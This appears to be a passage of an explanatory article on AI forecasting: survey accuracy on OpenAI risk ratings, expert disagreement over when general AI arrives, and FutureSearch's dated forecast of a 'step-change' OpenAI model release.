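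Some of the survey's errors came from misjudging companies. Several respondents thought developers would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these might attract scrutiny. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, which can trigger extra safeguards before a release. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. That gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Three questions can't establish much, but they are closer to release decisions than any benchmark. The forecasters did worse on them than on mathematics.

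### General AI decades away

Some forecasters expect general AI much later than Kokotajlo does. According to Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away, while Lifland's median was around 2031. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmark scores measure progress towards general AI. Two people can therefore expect the same scores, and perhaps the same releases, but disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive.

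A forecast date can also be very late because the definition is demanding. Suppose a panel of experts gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, AI will outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that their median year is 2050 if this happens before 2100. Their unconditional median is then later than 2050, since they give only a 40% chance (50% of 80%) that it happens by 2050.

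The panel's 2050 forecast and Kokotajlo's 2028 forecast don't necessarily disagree about the next few product launches. Kokotajlo's automated coder has to do one job at one company, while the panel's system also has to beat skilled lawyers, accountants and editors. An expert could consistently expect GPT-7 in 2028 and general AI in 2050. If new models kept taking the lead at the recent rate of 7.3 a year, about 170 would do so between now and 2050.

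A harder definition doesn't always produce a later date. The AI Digest respondents' milestone also seems to include physical work, and half of them still expected it by 2030, so the date also depends on who answers. But even if the imagined panel moved its median from 2050 to 2040, a forecast of what the public can use in 2028 would hardly change.

### A release with a demanding definition

While GPT-6.2 was still a rumour, FutureSearch forecast when OpenAI would release a "step-change" model. To count, the model must lead on most major benchmarks for four weeks, so the forecast is unusual in dating both a release and a level of ability.

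| Probability of a release by then | Date |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15 January 2027 |
| 25% | 15 June 2027 |
| 50% | 31 March 2028 |
| 75% | 31 December 2030 |

FutureSearch puts the 90th percentile at "never". The median is the same month as OpenAI's target for building an automated AI researcher, but either event could happen without the other.

The definition explains most of the wait until FutureSearch's median date of 31 March 2028. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and another 75 days would put OpenAI's next flagship at 31 January 2027, 14 months before that median. If OpenAI kept releasing a flagship every 75 days, it would release six or seven more after GPT-6.2 by the median date. A 50% chance that at least one of them meets the definition implies only about a 10% chance for each.

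The four-week rule alone doesn't justify such a low figure. All 12 OpenAI models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed first for at least 28 days, although FutureSearch calls the rule a severe hurdle because rivals release new models every two to six weeks. Leading most of the separate benchmarks is harder than leading one combined index, especially now that Anthropic is ahead in coding and Google in automation. A forecaster who kept the four-week rule but dropped the requirement to lead most benchmarks should expect a much earlier date.

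FutureSearch's forecast has a long tail because the three companies might keep dividing the benchmarks between them however good their models become. If every release had the same 10% chance of meeting the definition, the 75% date would be August 2029, but FutureSearch puts it 16 months later. It suggests that OpenAI may need a leap such as GPT-7 to break the pattern, but OpenAI could release a model called GPT-7 in 2027, lose half the benchmarks to Anthropic and Google within a month, and still not have met the definition in 2030.
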